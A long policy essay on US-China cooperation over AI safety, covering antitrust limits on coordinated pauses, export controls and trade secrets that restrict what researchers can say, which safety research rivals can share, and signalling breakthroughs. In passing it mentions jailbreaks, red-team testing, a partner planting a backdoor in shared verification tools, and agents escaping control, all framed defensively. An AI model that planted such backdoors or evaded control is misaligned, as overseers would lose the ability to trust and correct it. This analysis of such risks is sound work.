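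The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from a group of antitrust experts on whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change their guidance. At least one was willing to consider an exemption, because any explicit coordination without one might lead to more coordination.

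For most safety work, the opponents of an exemption have the better case. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes give the companies more room than the debate suggests. A jailbreak warning or a shared test needs at most a clear statement from the agencies. Ferguson might support one, since he voted to keep the old guidelines. The companies have been asking for such guidance for some time. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination current law permits.

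Guidance would help much less with a pause. Officials can promise not to sue, but they cannot overrule the Supreme Court's decision about the engineers or stop subscribers from suing. The waiver Amodei described would have had the same weakness if it came from the agencies alone. The Defense Production Act already lets a president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. But officials would have to supervise the arrangement, and the Trump administration has shown no wish to sponsor a slowdown.

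Congress could give firmer protection. Felstead suggests amending the joint research act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, for a limited time and subject to review. Alternatively, Congress could create an exemption for information about frontier AI, modeled on the one for cyber threats. He considers a direct legal duty the cleanest solution. If a statute required every developer to stop when its model passed a dangerous threshold, companies that stopped would be obeying the law and would not need to agree with each other.

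By November Amodei was also emphasising legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, although he rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. An American statute of this kind would not protect a company's private promise to stop on condition that a company in Beijing also stops. The two governments could instead agree on that condition and each impose it on its own companies.

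## What do export controls and secrecy stop researchers from saying?

Export controls limit what an American may explain to a foreigner about unpublished technology. They do not cover published science, and they probably do not cover the mere fact that a company has made a breakthrough, but company secrecy usually prevents researchers from sharing that. Chinese researchers face similar rules at home, and some also need permission to travel.

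### How export law reaches a conversation

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of goods, software and technology, along with some risky activities by Americans. The president acts mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's auditor. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

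In these regulations, "technology" means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint or an engineer's explanation of it. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout for American research universities, reproduces an early version of the rule. Under that version, people could "release" technology by letting foreigners inspect equipment or by talking to them, and the current version still covers both.

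Export controls also apply to conversations within the United States. If an engineer in San Francisco explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export." The rule does not apply if the Chinese colleague has a green card.

Most exports of technology don't need a licence. Whether one does depends on the technology, the country, the recipient and the use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's Commerce Control List covers sensitive items, such as technology for designing advanced chips or producing dangerous pathogens. Anything else subject to the regulations is classed as EAR99, and Americans can share it with most people in China without a licence. The list has no general entry for methods of training AI models.

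What a researcher may share can depend on the listener's employer. The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. An American needs a licence to share anything subject to the regulations, including EAR99 technology, with most Chinese organisations on the list, and officials start from a presumption of refusal. The Commerce Department added Huawei in 2019, Zhipu in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of AI in March 2025. People from all three have taken part in IDAIS or the Singapore exchange, so the list makes it harder to talk to some of the Chinese organisations that have been most willing to talk.

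In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES also reported the extension in *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). After that date, an American could need a licence to explain a method to a start-up half owned by Huawei, even if no licence was needed before.

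Separate rules restrict help for military users. Americans need a licence to send certain listed items to the Chinese armed forces, and to send anything subject to the regulations to Chinese military intelligence. They also may not support military-intelligence work in other ways, even by sharing information that the regulations otherwise leave unrestricted.

### What stays open

Information published in a journal, on a website or at an open conference is not subject to the EAR. Research intended for publication has similar protection. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The University of North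 Florida's *Exclusions & Exemptions from Export Controls* notes these exclusions also apply to deemed exports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that research intended for publication qualifies as fundamental research even if no journal accepts it. A researcher can also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, reviewers or the organisers of an open conference before it is published, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2018). A safety researcher at Stanford and one at Tsinghua can therefore usually write a paper together without an export licence.

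Company researchers often cannot rely on this. Once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR, even if the work behind it was ordinary science. Berkeley Lab's *Export Compliance Fundamental Research Decision Tree* (2020), a national laboratory's guide for its own staff, includes questions about confidentiality agreements and unpublished inventions for the same reason.

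If two laboratories want to talk privately, their lawyers will probably ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement, because without one each could lose legal protection for its secrets. But by agreeing to keep the results confidential, they give up the export-control exclusion for fundamental research. The law is therefore most lenient toward open exchanges, which a company worried about competitors would like least.

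### The rule on model weights

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. BIS first controlled them in January 2025, in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Another firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, noted that the rule excluded open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Companies from the United States and some allied countries could send controlled weights to many places without a licence, but not to China.

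On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it. This left model weights in doubt because, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out, BIS had not specifically addressed them. In March 2026 BIS withdrew a draft replacement it had sent for White House review two weeks earlier, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May GAO found that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had only promised not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply.

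A month later Commerce restricted two models without any general rule. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order applied to people inside the United States as well as abroad, and Fortune (2026) reports that it included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Kim (2026) reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* that Lutnick was worried about military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched the models off for everyone.

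Commerce lifted the restrictions within three weeks, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, thinks the reversal showed how hard such a restriction was to maintain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to let the government screen the users of a new model, as Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*.

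A new rule on remote access to chips clarified the position when it took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which it says nobody ever enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that 4E091 is gone. The United States now has no general control written for model weights, though Commerce could send another letter like the one in June.

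### Four disclosures in Beijing

An American researcher at a frontier AI developer visits Beijing and meets an old friend, who works either at a civilian university or for a company on the Entity List. The table shows whether she would need an export licence for what she tells or gives him in each case.

| What she does | Friend at an unlisted university | Friend at a company on the Entity List |
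|---|---|---|
| Summarises a published paper | No | No |
| Gives an unpublished evaluation result | Probably not | Not for a bare score, but probably for details of a secret test |
| Explains an unpublished training method | Probably not | Yes |
| Hands over the weights of a closed model | Probably not, unless Commerce has restricted that model | Yes |

She can safely discuss the published paper even with the listed company, because the Entity List restricts only things subject to the EAR. Her friend may then ask a question the paper does not answer, such as which of the authors' failed attempts nearly worked. If she answers from her company's private experiments, she has moved from the first row of the table to the third without noticing.

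An evaluation result is harder to classify. If she tells him that a model broke into 40% of the test networks, he learns what it can do but nothing he needs to build one. The score is therefore probably not "technology", though the prompts and software her company used for the test might be. Even if they are, the exclusion for fundamental research may protect her if the company plans to publish everything next month. But she would need a licence to share some results with anyone in China. For example, a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to produce a listed pathogen contains technology that BIS controls, whoever wrote it.

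A training method is plainly technology, but she doesn't need a licence to share it with the university because no entry on the control list covers it. She would need one to explain how to design the chips that the model runs on. Between January 2025 and November 2026 she would also, on paper, have needed a licence to give the university the weights of a very large closed model. She probably doesn't now, but giving them away without her company's permission would still be stealing perhaps the most valuable thing it owns.

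Like the bare score, the rumour about the Californian system does not explain how the system works. The former colleague who passed it to Beijing therefore probably broke no export rule, though he may well have broken a promise to his employer.

### The Chinese rules

China has its own export controls on technology. The government publishes a catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. To export a technology that needs a licence, a company must obtain a letter of intent from the commerce authorities before it begins substantive negotiations with a foreigner. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, officials added technology for personalised recommendations to the catalogue. The Export Control Law of 2020 also covers Chinese citizens and companies who provide controlled items to foreigners,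 similar to the American rule on deemed exports.

The Chinese government keeps lists of foreign companies too. In April 2025 it banned exports of dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) to 16 American organisations. It put another 11 on an "unreliable entity list", barring them from trade with China and new investment there. Those 11 were mainly makers of drones and other military equipment, not frontier AI developers. On November 9, 2026, the commerce ministry suspended both measures for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The suspensions expire around the same time as the American one.

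The state-secrets law is a more serious obstacle for researchers at state institutes. It covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. A 2024 revision added rules for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if they leaked. Someone at CAICT could discuss a published safety framework, but might hesitate to describe how a ministry had reacted to it. An engineer at a private company is less likely to handle official secrets, although work for a government customer could change that. Foreigners find it hard to judge what the rules forbid, and their Chinese colleagues may not be sure either.

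The Chinese government also restricts who can attend a meeting. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. According to The Standard's summary of the report, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, the officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the Americans would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. GZERO Media (2025) stressed that these were warnings from officials in technology centres such as Beijing and Shanghai, not an official ban. By May 2026 the restrictions seemed tighter. Park (2026), in *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself*, reported that some of the industry's most prominent people needed government approval to go abroad.

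According to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*, those who did travel had to report their contacts in detail when they came home. An American who confides in a Chinese engineer at a conference should therefore assume that officials will hear about it. That may help someone who wants Beijing to get a warning, as it did when Topchiev reported to Khrushchev after his trips. But it also makes an indiscreet remark riskier, and probably makes the Chinese engineer more careful about whom he is seen with.

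Asia Society describes reports that American border officers turned back about 20 Chinese scholars with valid visas, after which Beijing warned its citizens to avoid Seattle's airport. Neither government has stopped all travel. Chinese scientists took part in the IDAIS meeting in London in April 2026, and *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) mentions that Concordia AI's delegation attended events around the UN General Assembly that autumn. People who explain Chinese policy to foreigners seem to travel more easily than people who build the models.

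### What companies keep secret

An employee's strongest legal reason to keep quiet about a breakthrough is their duty to the company. American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method easily qualifies. An unpublished test score might too, since a rival could use it to decide how fast to move. So trade-secret law may bar the researcher in Beijing from mentioning the score even if export law allows it.

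The penalties are much heavier when the secret goes to a foreign state. Under the Economic Espionage Act, someone who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. His conduct was very different from warning a Chinese colleague about a jailbreak, but company lawyers in California know the case.

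Employment contracts usually go further than trade-secret law, covering confidential information of any kind and continuing to apply after the employee leaves. Californian companies rely heavily on these clauses because they generally can't stop staff from joining a competitor. Federal law lets employees disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but this protection doesn't cover telling a laboratory in Beijing, even to warn it about a dangerous mistake.

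A company can permit employees to share its secrets. But American developers have been restricting Chinese access to their products. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever it was based. These policies cover customers, so an employee can discuss research with a scientist at Tsinghua without breaking them. However, an employee who knows the company won't sell even to Chinese-owned firms abroad is unlikely to ask for permission to call a firm in China.

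Chinese engineers need their employers' permission to talk about their work, for much the same reasons. They can discuss their open-weight models more freely, but training data and failed experiments usually remain secret, as they do at labs in California.

### How uncertainty silences lawful talk

Companies forbid many conversations that the law would allow, and they have an understandable reason. A company should approve a conversation if its benefit b is larger than the probability p that officials will call it a violation, multiplied by the cost F of that finding:

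b > pF.

Suppose an American company could give a warning about a jailbreak that would make a Chinese model safer. The warning would save the public $10 million but is worth only $100,000 to the company. If the company's lawyers see a 1% risk of a case that would cost $50 million, the expected cost is $500,000, so the company keeps quiet even though the public benefit is twenty times that cost. Better guidance that cut the risk to 0.1% would lower the expected cost to $50,000, and the company would give the warning. The employee who gives it has more to fear than the company does, because a deliberate violation of export law can bring 20 years in prison.

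After the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, American engineers no longer knew what they could say in the international bodies that write technical standards, where Huawei was active. Some companies participated less in the discussions. The listing, which was meant to weaken Huawei, gave it more influence over the standards. In 2020 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that allowed Americans to share some technology with Huawei for standards work, and it later extended the permission to other companies on the list.

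Universities can also be stricter than the rules. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff that the exclusion for fundamental research does not cover work done outside the United States, but the text of the EAR exclusion has no such limit. The university may be giving one cautious answer for both the EAR and the tighter arms export regulations, which the page also covers. A professor who follows this guidance might turn down a joint paper in Shanghai that export law would allow. Bucknall and colleagues found that academics are expected to check partners against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, but that few of these tools help them judge the risks of a particular technology.

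Companies also have reason to doubt that today's interpretation will last, so their lawyers may take little comfort in the fact that no current rule forbids a particular conversation. For years BIS held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export, as long as the foreigner could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the related view on cloud computing to a 2009 opinion, which BIS repeated in 2014. The letter to Anthropic, however, treated access to a hosted model as something Commerce could restrict. Egan's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the government had not published it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access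 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they needed controls based on their users' nationality. The November rule added to the doubt, since Morrison Foerster found that BIS had made "contestable assertions" in it about the legality of older data centre arrangements.

### The case for strict rules

Supporters of strict controls point first to what advanced models could do for the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services. In the November rule, BIS lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "algorithmic theft" among the dangers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as a way to protect America's lead. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said the best American AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

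The argument about chips also applies to some conversations. Under the new rule, a data centre abroad generally needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips supply. If an American engineer taught one of those companies to train the same model with half the computing, that would help the company as much as doubling its chips. Nobody could take the lesson back, and the engineer might not realise how much it had helped, because even a remark that seems trivial could let a Chinese laboratory skip an expensive experiment.

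Researchers also can't easily know who else will learn what they tell a friend at a civilian university. The university may work with the armed forces, or officials may ask about the conversation when the friend gets home. Employees can follow a simple ban more easily than they can judge each listener, and the ban protects them from being flattered or pressed into saying too much.

This is a good argument for guarding training methods and weights. By the same reasoning, the present rules are too loose, because they let an American explain a valuable secret method to any Chinese company that isn't on a list, as long as her employer agrees. But the argument is a poor reason to stay silent about accidents and jailbreaks, because a rival would learn little from them about training a better model. American officials missed a similar distinction when fear of espionage helped end the nuclear safeguards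 work with China.

### Making it safer to talk

The most useful change would be a general licence, a published permission that anyone can use without applying. BIS could allow American developers to tell any civilian AI developer, listed or not, about jailbreaks, accidents and the results of dangerous-capability tests, provided they left out training methods, weights and anything that would help a weapon maker. The permission for standards bodies is a close precedent. Companies could ask for something similar now, because BIS is taking comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027. Appearing to help Zhipu and Huawei would be a political risk for the administration, so it would probably want a short list of permitted subjects.

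Official clearance would suit conversations that a general rule can't anticipate. A company can already ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence, but a licence can take up to 90 days, which is far too long when attackers are using a flaw. Researchers who plan to publish can voluntarily submit their work for government review, and it keeps its status as fundamental research if they release it in line with the review. An emergency desk at the Commerce Department that answered within a day would help more with accidents, provided its answer protected the company from prosecution. American officials would also learn of the problem before Beijing did, which might make them more willing to agree.

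Permission from the US government would be of little use if Chinese engineers could not reply. The Chinese government could give its companies a matching list of safety subjects they may discuss without getting a technology-export licence or reporting each contact. The two governments could exchange their lists in their AI talks even if they agreed on nothing else.

Meeting in a neutral country removes only some of the obstacles. American export rules apply to the technology and the people wherever they are, so an engineer who explains a method to Huawei in Singapore needs the same licence as in Beijing. Chinese guests avoid an American visa interview and some of the fear of arrest, but those who need approval to leave China still need it for Singapore. A video call requires no travel but is easier for both governments to monitor. For the Chinese engineers who know most about unreleased models,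 the easiest place to meet is probably Beijing or Shanghai, where IDAIS has already held two of its five meetings. The Americans would then need their employers' permission to travel and would have to decide which laptops to take.

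## Which safety research can rivals share at low risk?

Export rules let American and Chinese scientists share a good deal of safety research, but some of it could still help a rival or give away secrets. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas and concluded that ways of checking claims about AI systems and shared procedures for developing them safely suit rivals best. They were more wary of shared computing infrastructure and of joint tests, especially those involving biological or nuclear weapons.

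Cooperation can mean coordination or collaboration. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge a shared view or pursue the same goal separately, as ministers from 27 countries and the European Union did when they signed a statement on AI in Seoul in 2024. Parties collaborate when they work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Collaboration exposes more of each party's work, because engineers who write software together see much of what the others do, while two laboratories can adopt the same definition of an accident without meeting.

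### Four ways sharing can backfire

Joint safety research may advance AI everywhere as a side effect, which is bad for a country that wanted to be the only one with a new ability, and possibly for everyone if the ability is dangerous. It may also help the rival in particular, since a laboratory that is behind usually has more to learn. Some projects expose secrets about things other than AI. For example, researchers need to know where a country's networks are weak to estimate how much damage an AI-run cyberattack could do to them. A partner with access to a system can also abuse that access, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will run.

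Bucknall and colleagues rated each research area against these four risks.

| Research area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
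| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The 22 authors reasoned from the literature and historical cases. They did not set up joint projects to measure what leaked. None lists a Chinese institution, and two work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings and has an interest in cooperation. Chinese experts might well consider foreign inspectors in a data centre a larger risk than the table shows. The authors left the benefits of each area for later research, so a low risk rating doesn't show that the work is worth doing.

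### Checking claims and agreeing on procedures

Verification researchers look for technical ways to confirm or refute a claim about an AI system. For example, a company names the data it used to train a model, and an auditor checks whether the claim is true. If the auditor instead tries to discover what data the company used, that is an investigation.

American and Chinese engineers could, for instance, develop a tool that reports how much computing a data centre has used for training. It would not improve anyone's models, and the two sides could agree beforehand on what it reveals. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let members fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew how much the others could see.

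The project would still carry some risk. Engineers who build a monitor into a chip may need to know details that the chip's maker keeps secret, and inspectors who visit a data centre will see its security systems. A partner might plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws. The methods are also immature. For example, mathematical proofs that software meets its specification don't yet work for language models.

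Protocols are written procedures and standards. A useful joint project would be to agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious one must be before a company reports it, what the report contains and who receives it. The two governments need something like this for the incident channel they announced in September. Protocols score best because they mostly record what both sides already know. Even a standard for protecting model weights can be fairly safe to share, since countries have long agreed on cryptographic standards through the International Organization for Standardization while keeping their own implementations secret.

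Rivals can also jointly review the evidence at low risk, as in the Singapore consensus. Governments nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but independent experts made the final decisions about its content.

The main danger of sharing protocols is political. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over domestic ones, and Chinese authorities have used this to hold foreign companies to telecommunications standards that Chinese firms had largely pushed through. Bucknall and colleagues regard such abuse as exceptional. I think their ratings obscure a bigger drawback, which is that protocols are safe to share partly because they contain little that is new. A shared incident form, for example, would not teach a laboratory in Beijing how to keep its agents from escaping.

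### Shared computers and dangerous tests

Infrastructure means the equipment and software that safety researchers use. Two government-backed testing programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, are safer examples, and researchers in both countries could extend such software together without revealing much. A shared computing cluster, modeled on the CERN physics laboratory, would be far more ambitious. It would let academics study models too large for their own machines, but a partner could also use the chips to train something dangerous or tamper with the system. The partners could at least monitor each other's use of the cluster.

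An essay in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, considers the bold idea that the United States and China share their best models so that neither gains by racing. It asks what would stop either country from secretly building a better model and sharing an inferior one.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Rivals can work together on tests for false or biased answers at fairly low risk, and Chinese and American researchers could help each other test models in Chinese and English. They could also study how to detect when a model has seen the test questions during training, which inflates its score.

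Tests for biological or nuclear dangers are harder to share because the testers need specialist knowledge. To find out whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, they have to know which steps amateurs usually fail at and what a correct answer looks like. A good set of questions and answers is therefore partly a guide to making one. The people best qualified to write nuclear tests would be weapons scientists, and their governments would be very unlikely to let them compare answers with scientists from rival nations. A group that wanted to build a dangerous model could also use the tests to measure its progress.

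Testers also try to get a model to perform as well as it can, and their techniques can be valuable in themselves. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later put the instruction into their products. In an article summarised in ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro recommends joint red-team testing, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. He points out that the two countries don't need common laws for it. But a red team needs access to the model, so this would be riskier than exchanging methods. Early experiments suggest that secure computing environments could keep the test questions private.

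### Does safety research make models more capable?

AI researchers have argued for years about which safety research also makes models more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls these unintended gains "capabilities externalities" and recommends measuring them by checking whether a safety method also raises scores on ordinary tests of ability. It gives the example of anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs and can improve without making the model much more capable. Training on people's ratings is the usual example of a safety method that also increases capability.

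The label "safety" is a poor guide to which methods rivals can share at low risk. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability, so a company could improve its safety score just by training a bigger model. Negotiators therefore cannot use these benchmarks to identify techniques that are safe to share, although the correlation does not prove that any particular safety technique makes models more capable.

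Publishing methods for keeping AI under control can help a rival use models it already has. A company or an army may be holding back a powerful model because the model is unreliable, and a method that makes it obedient would let them use it. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in arguing that a country can publish these methods without losing any strategic advantage because they don't help anyone train bigger models.

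Chris McGuire, who led US policy towards China on AI at Biden's National Security Council, is much more suspicious of cooperation. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing uses safety dialogues to get technology it needs to catch up, and that neither country should help the other develop advanced models. He would accept a dialogue confined to safety if Washington tightened export controls at the same time. But if safety methods help make a model usable, his rule against helping the other country would exclude a lot of technical collaboration.

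Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, gives the best reply. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Let A be the harm Americans expect from accidents with Chinese models, and K the harm they would suffer if those models became twice as capable. If a technique cuts the accidents by a share s and raises capability by a share g, and harm grows in proportion to capability, sharing it makes sense when

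sA > gK.

With Sheehan's figures, K would have to be more than 12.5 times A before Americans should keep the technique to themselves. McGuire might accept that ratio, because he thinks Chinese cyberattacks and military operations using AI may soon be the largest threat to American security. The figures are hypothetical, and nobody has a reliable way to measure "25% safer".

McGuire makes a strong case against sharing training methods or ways to draw out a model's best performance, but a weak one against sharing a common definition of an incident, which would help neither side build anything. Sheehan accepts that it can be hard to separate testing for an ability from creating it, and would move to broader discussion of testing if the technical details proved too risky. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly suggests discussing how to govern models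 instead of the core technology. Sheehan adds that the next advance in safety could come from China, and Americans would then hope to learn from it.

### How much do they already write together?

Joint papers are the easiest form of collaboration to count. Since 2017, Americans writing AI safety papers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. But Americans wrote a large majority of their safety papers without a foreign co-author. For AI as a whole, The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) reports more than 46,000 joint American-Chinese papers in a decade.

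Newer figures suggest that the collaboration is continuing but is a small part of the field. *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, Knight's study of a leading AI conference, found 141 papers that involved laboratories in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, but Knight used an AI coding tool for the count, so a difference this small may not mean much. Chinese researchers also build on American work without American co-authors. Llama, Meta's open model, featured in 106 of the Chinese papers.

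China is a less prominent partner for the United States in research on bias, one of the safer subjects to share. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 13 American-Chinese papers, fewer than Americans wrote with researchers in Britain (29), Canada (17) or Germany (14). ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* describes the two countries' research as drifting apart across 74 critical technologies. These counts exclude unpublished work, so they show how many scientists know each other but very little about what companies tell each other.

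### Do the two countries worry about the same things?

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two authors independently judged how closely the countries agreed on each subject, then resolved any differences between their judgments.

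There was strong agreement that AI should be reliable and that users should know how it works. Agreement was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities and testing, and weak on privacy, risk assessments and the disclosure of information. Weak agreement on disclosure is awkward for anyone who hopes to build a channel, because channels are meant for sharing information.

Even where both countries mention a danger, they may mean different things. CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's institute, tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", a category that also included gambling and pornography. The testers checked whether a model would produce forbidden text. In American documents, the question was how much a model would add to what a would-be weapon maker could already find online. A model that recited a well-known textbook could fail the Chinese test and pass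 the American one. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) also found that the two countries shared an understanding of some concrete dangers, and that China was concerned about text that violates "Socialist values".

The comparison is already old, because Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024 and much of the American material came from a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Chinese documents have since moved closer to American researchers' concerns. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

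Negotiators also have to consider which subjects governments could keep discussing during a political dispute. For *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from Track 2 or AI safety work to rate twelve subjects for government talks. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, biological and other mass-casualty weapons ranked near the top, though the respondents were few and came largely from his own contacts. Bucknall and colleagues consider tests for those weapons hard to share, but officials could still exchange general warnings and agree that terrorists must not get AI help with such weapons, while each country kept its test questions private.

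### A common test for a breakthrough

Suppose the Californian company with the rumoured system announces that the system now does 90% of the company's research. If the research consists of 90 tasks that take an hour each and ten that take 40 hours each, and the system can do only the short ones, it does 90% of the tasks but only 18% of the work measured in hours. The managers in Beijing would react very differently to those two figures. The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries, so a company could report either 10% or 88%.

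Researchers from both countries could settle these questions in advance by agreeing on the kinds of task, how to weight them and how many attempts to allow. They have already begun comparing vocabulary. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes a glossary from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two groups published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026, but there is no formal process for bringing its definitions into American technical standards, so officials may keep using the same words for different things. Kimmel warns that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may partly mean technology that foreigners cannot control.

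Some people in China are also interested in common tests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who chairs a new Chinese standards group, called at its first meeting in March for work on mutual international recognition of evaluation results.

The laboratories would need to agree on a test before anyone had a breakthrough to report, because afterwards each side would suspect the other of choosing a test that supported its claims. A test of automated research is also more sensitive than a test for bias, because the laboratories are competing to build models that would score highly on it. They could publish the method and a few sample tasks, and leave the remaining tasks with a third party so that nobody could train on them. Chinese officials would then know what a score of 90 meant, but would still have to decide whether to believe a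 laboratory that reported one.

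## Can a private channel carry believable news of a breakthrough?

A laboratory can convince a rival that it has made a breakthrough by showing what its new system does. Convincing a rival that it has not made one is much harder, and that is what the Californian company would need to do for the managers in Beijing if the rumour is false. Even a message that is believed may not help, because in some models of technology races, competitors take more risks once they know who is ahead and by how much.

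### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. It works well between people who want the same thing, such as two drivers signalling which way they will turn. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved that the more the two sides' interests differ, the less a listener can learn from cheap talk. Rival laboratories both want to avoid a disaster, but each also wants to win, so they can believe each other more easily about accidents than about progress.

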